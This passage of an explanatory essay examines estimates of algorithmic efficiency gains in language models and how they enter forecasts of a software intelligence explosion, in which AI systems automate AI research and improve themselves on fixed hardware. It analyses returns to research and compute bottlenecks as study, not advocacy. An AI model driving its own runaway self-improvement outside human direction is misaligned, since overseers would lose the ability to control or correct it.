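The August 2025 argument was based on experience, not measurements, but it included a proposed test, which was to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, researchers published the results of a very similar experiment.

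The researchers picked one openly published recipe (network design, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and much more carefully filtered set. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. The training budgets ranged from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and the researchers searched for the best split between parameters and tokens at each one.

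The models had learned from different text, so their losses weren't comparable. The experiments instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, or 1.51 per year. Six years of better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7, or 1.24 per year.

Changing the recipe and the data together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or 15-fold over the six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to 44-fold. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap heavily, as did those from the parts of the transformer in the ablations.

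This affects how much credit data should get. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, introducing new data first gives a factor of 12, and new recipes then multiply that by only 1.25. In the other order, new recipes give a factor of 3.7, and new data multiplies that by about 4. Averaging the logarithms over the two orders, as a Shapley value does, attributes about 72% of the gain to data and 28% to recipes.

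Why is 1.57 so far below the threefold yearly gain of the regression? The researchers give several reasons:

- Some innovations pay off only in larger models or with longer texts.
- Better tokenizers, and designs that make a finished model cheaper to run, don't register in this experiment.
- Another choice of recipe or collection for a given year would have changed the result.
- Ten easy tests reward different things from perplexity, and harder tests of coding or mathematics would reward different things again.

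The starting point is a further reason to expect a slower rate. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the search for the best split gives even the 2019 recipe the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. The comparison therefore excludes the two improvements behind most of Gundlach and colleagues' total.

The choice of tests especially affects the data result. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an older collection. For variety, its makers included patents, legal opinions, computer code and medical papers, which are little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile could have come out ahead on a benchmark of legal or medical questions.

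It is also unclear whether data would still contribute the most with more compute. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal. Large models can tolerate mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites research claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The researchers themselves think new recipes mainly made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't detect that. It also leaves out synthetic and expert-written data, on which the big companies spend much of their money, so data's share at the frontier could be higher or lower than 72%.

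### A sceptical count and a reply

Byrnes argues that progress in the learning algorithm itself has been slow. Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he puts all such improvements since 2018 at less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5 for the small changes tested in the ablations, and another 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He thinks the regression's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of scale-dependent improvements.

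He counts other kinds of progress separately. Methods that let models handle long texts are probably very important, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. Tuning software to particular chips takes constant work, but the gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. He also puts better data and training models to reason in their own categories, and he thinks "efficiency" is a poor description of the latter.

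As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It trains a model to GPT-2's level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests splitting this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the example shows that his account is possible but doesn't test it. He says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

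A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed 15 untested ones from recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One was the optimiser Muon, which the commenter credited with about a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers 2012 to 2023, the period of Ho and colleagues' estimate, and that the listed innovations fall outside its scope.

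This is a good defence of the paper but not of Byrnes's estimate, which runs to the present. He partly accepted the point and raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. A count like this can only grow as people remember more innovations, though the ablations suggest that those added later would contribute less than their separate gains imply.

The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains this. Byrnes thinks the data might, because Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better tuning at DeepMind could also explain it. This is the kind of case Whitfill had in mind, and it is a problem for any method that uses a model's date to represent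 the quality of its algorithms.

### Speedrun records

Innovations too small or too new for the ablations appear in public contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can, using fixed data and eight GPUs. Every record comes with its code and training curves. Gundlach used these records in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) to estimate each entry's compute.

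The contestants reduced the required compute roughly 30-fold. Almost all the time they saved came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips added only a factor of 1.1. This suggests that studies that count only FLOP don't miss much, though the baseline software was already fast, which left little room to improve chip use. Gundlach treats the baseline as representative of 2019 methods and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives a factor of 1.61 a year.

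The earlier version of Gundlach's paper implies almost the same rate for models of about this size, a factor of 1.58 a year. But the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the paper's figure includes the arrival of the transformer, while the speedrun started with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the innovations in the paper give a total gain of a factor of 2.85, while the speedrun's rate gives 6.8. Gundlach thinks his paper probably missed some innovations from those years, which concedes part of the commenter's objection.

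The 6.8, however, is 1.61 compounded four times, not a measurement of those years. The contestants made their improvements from 2024 onwards, and some of their ideas didn't exist in 2023. The contestants also optimised for one small model and one loss target, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains were similar but slightly smaller. None of the ideas in the contest shows the strong dependence on scale that the move from LSTMs to transformers did.

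The speedrun fixes the training data, so Gundlach used Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 to estimate the gain from better data. With a newer, education-focused dataset, Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag using about a tenth of the tokens. Multiplying this roughly tenfold reduction by the speedrun's gain gives about 300-fold over seven years, or 2.2-fold a year.

Gundlach attributes only part of that gain to better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many passes through a small dataset, and it could have saved much of the compute by collecting more pages of the same quality. He estimates the gain from quality alone at a factor of 2 to 4, but with large uncertainty, because OpenAI never said how many passes it used. He says the exercise made him more doubtful that most progress comes from data, though he still finds the idea plausible for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set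 of very hard mathematics problems.

### What a yearly trend can attribute to new ideas

When an innovation's gain grows with compute, efficiency can appear to rise every year without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues use their own estimates to show that the apparent rate depends on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. If developers train one design, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts, on compute budgets that grow about fourfold a year, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a transformer without mixture-of-experts. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless we know which old algorithm it was measured against.

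Another commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that growing budgets would inflate the regression's estimate of progress from new ideas. Ho and colleagues' dataset contains many models of different sizes from the years after 2018. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the date should have no effect on loss, and the estimated progress should be zero.

That would be right if the equation had the correct slope for transformers, but its preferred form fits the same exponents to transformers and recurrent networks alike. The simplified equation from the discussion of uncertainty shows what goes wrong. Measured progress is $g = t/b - k$, where $t$ is the yearly fall in log loss, $b$ is the fitted exponent on compute and $k$ is the yearly growth in log compute. Suppose the true exponent for transformers is 0.05 and algorithms have stopped improving, so that $t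 = 0.05k$. If the less steep curves of the older networks pull the fitted exponent down to 0.04, then

$$g = \frac{0.05k}{0.04} - k = 0.25k$$

With compute doubling every six months, $k$ is 1.39 and $g$ is 0.35. The regression would then estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, even in a field with no new ideas. These exponents are invented, but the real error is likely in the same direction, because the actual fitted slope does seem too low.

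The date in such an equation stands for everything that changed over the years and isn't covered by the other terms. That includes new designs, cleaner text and longer contexts, and it can also include the growing return on a few old ideas. These don't need to be separated to estimate how much more a leading company got from each unit of compute in 2023 than in 2014. But the trend can't show how many new ideas there were, or how fast efficiency would have risen if budgets had stayed the same. Answering those questions requires experiments that keep the budget fixed while changing recipes and data. The experiments that come closest to this since GPT-2 found efficiency rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.2 with Gundlach's rough allowance for data, and all of them used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

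## How the estimates entered arguments about an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could then do the same, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers now use Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress to argue about whether this could happen through software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

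### The measurements Yudkowsky asked for

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's idea into a question about rates of return, asking how much more ability an AI system gets back when it puts its ability into improving AI. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

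Yudkowsky claimed only that a small difference around a threshold can lead to very different outcomes, not that AI behaves like uranium. He asked people on each side to state their view as a curve relating cumulative investment to output, and then to say which curves history rules out. He thought history already ruled out most of the curves that don't lead to an explosion.

Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers in recent competitions improved by only 5% to 15% a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50% to 100% figure "with low confidence".

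Grace also points out that the same progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on the unit used to measure it. She suggests measuring output in the same unit as input to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate. But she found research effort much harder to measure than results, so most of her data are about results. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is unclear how many hours the work took or how many of the ideas came from elsewhere.

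The Epoch AI studies gave these arguments a useful unit by measuring algorithmic progress in terms of compute, which automated researchers would also run on. However, the studies did not measure research effort. A threefold efficiency gain each year supports the case for self-improvement much more strongly if the number of researchers barely grew than if it also tripled every year.

### Rates in forecasts of advanced AI

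Some forecasts need only the rate of algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's halving times and a summary of Grace's, then assumed slower progress. One of her reasons was that such a model might require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Another, according to Ho's February 2026 post for Epoch AI, was that progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on real tasks. Ho also says that Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his work on takeoff speeds, which includes a 2023 compute-centred model of how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to nearly all of it.

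These choices can move a forecast by years. Suppose the model needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone can afford, and budgets stay fixed. Halving the required compute ten times would close the gap, which would take about 13 years at 16 months per halving but less than seven years at eight months. Ho cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that Cotra's original median of around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated software progress.

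Once AI systems do the research themselves, the rate of progress depends on how efficiency responds to research effort, so it can no longer be a fixed input to the forecast.

### Returns to software research

Researchers describe that response with a single number, the returns to software research, or $r$. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by $2^r$. If $R$ is cumulative effort and $A$ is efficiency, both relative to some starting point, then

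$$A = R^r$$

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort they add per month is proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto A = R^r$$

If $r$ is 1, effort and efficiency grow exponentially. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the formula reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date, though physical limits would stop real progress well before then.

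Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

- If the next doubling needs six papers, they take three months. The one after that needs 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress fizzles out.
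- If the next doubling needs only three papers, they take 1.5 months. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and all the later doublings together fit within eight months of the start.

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but it matters whether each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. The two cases correspond to $r$ values of about 0.63 and 1.7.

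Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last. With $r$ at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, efficiency still rises about 30-fold within ten months, so a fizzle could include a period of very fast progress. With $r$ at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so if the first takes a month, the fifth takes less than five days.

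The argument is only weakly connected to the published estimates, because Epoch AI's two studies measured the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Developers could use gains in training efficiency to build smarter models instead of running more of them, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

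### Estimating the research effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated $r$ for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they combined an estimate of algorithmic progress with a measure of how many researchers worked in the field. The table gives their 90% intervals, and their central estimates as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | 90% interval |
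|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

With efficiency doubling every nine months, an $r$ of 1.4 would mean that research effort in vision doubled about every 13 months. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has the best data, because program ratings show progress year by year instead of as one average rate.

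The easy way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that for chess, this method probably overestimates the returns substantially. Eth and Davidson use it for algorithms in general. They divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees of about 7% a year and get 4, though they advise treating the result with particular caution.

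For language models, the answer depends on how one measures effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first used the number of published papers. Their central estimate of $r$ was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, and they describe its 90% interval as above 1. They then tried growth in staff and compute spending at OpenAI since late 2022. In natural logarithms, compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending. With efficiency growing threefold a year, or 1.1 in logarithms,

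$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

With these inputs, $r$ reaches the threshold of 1 when efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. The central estimate from the language-model regression is just below that rate. Its interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year corresponds to values of $r$ from 0.35 to 3.6, a range too wide to determine whether an explosion would happen.

Both measures of effort are incomplete. Counting papers on language leaves out vision research that language researchers borrowed from, and OpenAI's payroll leaves out academics whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute grew more slowly, so including them would raise $r$. But ideas from outside the big companies may matter less if they fail at the scale of frontier models. The dates also match poorly, since the research inputs come from 2022 to 2025 and most of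 the evidence for threefold progress comes from earlier years.

### Putting a faster rate into the formula

If research effort grew at the same pace, faster measured progress means higher returns. In that case, $r$ is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor. Ho now prefers tenfold a year to threefold, mainly because older estimates leave out post-training. The change multiplies $r$ by

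$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

The vision estimate would not change, but the OpenAI calculation would give an $r$ of 2.0 instead of 0.96. Ho says in his post that the higher rate should raise estimates of $r$ several-fold. A little over twofold is more accurate, though that is still enough to put many of them above the threshold.

He credits Eth and Davidson with pointing out that threefold a year is too low, but their own figure is more modest. They call the eight-month doubling time "likely conservative" because it excludes post-training, and they compare it with the price of running language models of equal quality, which halved about every 3.6 months. That rate probably overstates algorithmic progress, since prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. They settle on a doubling time between the two, six months, which is fourfold a year. Using it would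 raise $r$ by only a quarter to a third.

Eth and Davidson get most of their increase from other adjustments. They start mainly from the vision estimate and allow up to a doubling of $r$ for post-training and other gains that multiply with training efficiency. They allow perhaps another doubling for capabilities that efficiency doesn't capture, which brings their best guess for $r$ to between 1 and 4. These adjustments are plausible guesses rather than measurements. Ho's tenfold rate already includes post-training, so applying the post-training adjustment to it would count those gains twice.

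The calculation also assumes that effort grew no faster in the years of tenfold progress. If progress sped up because companies hired more people and bought more chips, the faster rate is weak evidence about the returns to each doubling of effort.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts prepare for governments, also uses these rates, citing efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year. In the OpenAI calculation, that range gives an $r$ between 0.6 and 1.6, so a government that accepts it still can't tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

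### Compute for experiments

All these estimates come from a period when researchers' compute for experiments grew every year. If the number of AI researchers soars while hardware stays fixed, each will have less to experiment with. Eth and Davidson therefore reduce their best guess for $r$ from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

Ho and Whitfill calculate the reduction with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, which makes research output proportional to $K^{0.67}L^{0.33}$, where $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is research labour. With $K$ fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 26%. The relevant returns fall to a third of $r$.

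| Efficiency gain per year | $r$ from OpenAI's inputs | Returns with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Even tenfold progress a year leaves the returns below 1. For the returns to exceed 1, progress would have to be about 32-fold a year, which is near the upper end of Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Compute could limit progress more than the Cobb–Douglas formula implies, because in that formula enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Other formulas limit how much extra labour can help. One example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30. That limit would rule out endless acceleration at fixed compute, but a 30-fold speed-up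 would still shorten an eight-month doubling time to about eight days.

The outcome depends on how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need. If the compute needed for a useful experiment falls in proportion to efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments each time efficiency doubles, and the Cobb–Douglas correction disappears. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could design better experiments, find bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear.

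Running small experiments with less compute doesn't help much if an idea has to be tested at frontier scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace research compute. According to Ho and Whitfill, the data suggest that labour can replace compute if one ignores the need for frontier-scale experiments, but that the two are strong complements (neither is much use without the other) if one accounts for it. The conclusion therefore depends on how large the experiments must be, which may matter more than a better estimate of yearly progress.

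### Training compute as a bottleneck

Ho argued in a February 2026 post that even if AI researchers had all the compute they needed for experiments, they might lack the larger training runs that make some innovations valuable. Because the gains from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling seem to grow with training compute, much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few old ideas. A formula that attributes all of that progress to research effort overstates $r$.

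The size of the overstatement depends on how fast efficiency would have risen at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare a gain of 1.3 times a year at a small fixed budget with 2.1 times a year when budgets grow. Correcting for this difference would cut $r$ by nearly two-thirds, more than canceling the increase from Ho's faster rate. But the correction relies on very small models and a long extrapolation, and it concerns pre-training, while the tenfold rate includes post-training. The two changes could therefore be similar in size, but it is unclear which is larger.

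Ho says that, to his knowledge, no existing model of a software explosion explicitly accounts for this. A year earlier, Eth and Davidson had suggested something similar, that researchers may have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale of hardware and would run out of them if hardware stopped growing. They allowed for steeper diminishing returns in their discussion, but their formula has no term for training scale.

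Ho considers several ways around the bottleneck:

- AI researchers might find an innovation that gives much better results at the training budgets they already have, even if it looks unimpressive in small tests.
- They might find a great many smaller innovations that help equally at every scale.
- A large population of researchers smarter than any human might succeed where people have failed.
- Better data might improve models without larger training runs, for example through better practice environments for reinforcement learning.

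He thinks the first two are probably hard, or people would have found such innovations already. This suspicion is reasonable, but the lack of such discoveries so far isn't strong evidence for it. Leading companies could count on much larger budgets every year, so they had less reason to look for improvements that didn't require more money. Researchers with small budgets did have that reason and haven't found a substitute for scale, but there were never millions of them.

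The argument about data could be the most important, because gains from better data may depend less on training scale, and AI systems can already write and filter training material. In their November 2025 post, Ho and Whitfill wrote that an intelligence explosion would look less likely if most progress came from better data, though they added in a note that AI systems might improve the data too. In his February 2026 post, Ho presented data as a possible way past the training-compute bottleneck. Both views can be right, because relying on better data would slow the feedback loop if human experts had to write it, but not if AI systems could produce and check it.

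Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before studying the question, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. He gives around a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

### The call for experiments

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistics on existing data will settle much. They also doubt the formula, which economists developed for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. People now apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The formula puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress from an enormous number of researchers. In practice, some experiments have to finish before others can start. Phil Trammell examines the same limit in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software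 progress*. He argues that models of an explosion omit a parameter for the ability to divide research into parallel tasks and recombine the results, and that limits on this ability could delay an explosion even after full automation.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on the points where the models disagree:

1. Control the algorithms and training data separately to see how much of the progress comes from each.
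2. Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they innovate.
3. Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones.

The September 2026 experiment with recipes and text collections has since begun to answer the first question at small scale. Assigning compute budgets at random would address Whitfill's objection that better labs may choose different amounts of compute, and would show directly how much a compute shortage slows research. The third experiment is relevant to both kinds of compute bottleneck, but it is the most expensive because testing at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

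A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, questioned the whole approach and suggested instead studying the tasks that AI systems would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as the need to learn from few examples or to keep learning on the job. This is a fair point about whether and when full automation will happen. But the value of $r$ matters only after full automation, and evidence about which tasks AI can do won't show whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less time than the last.
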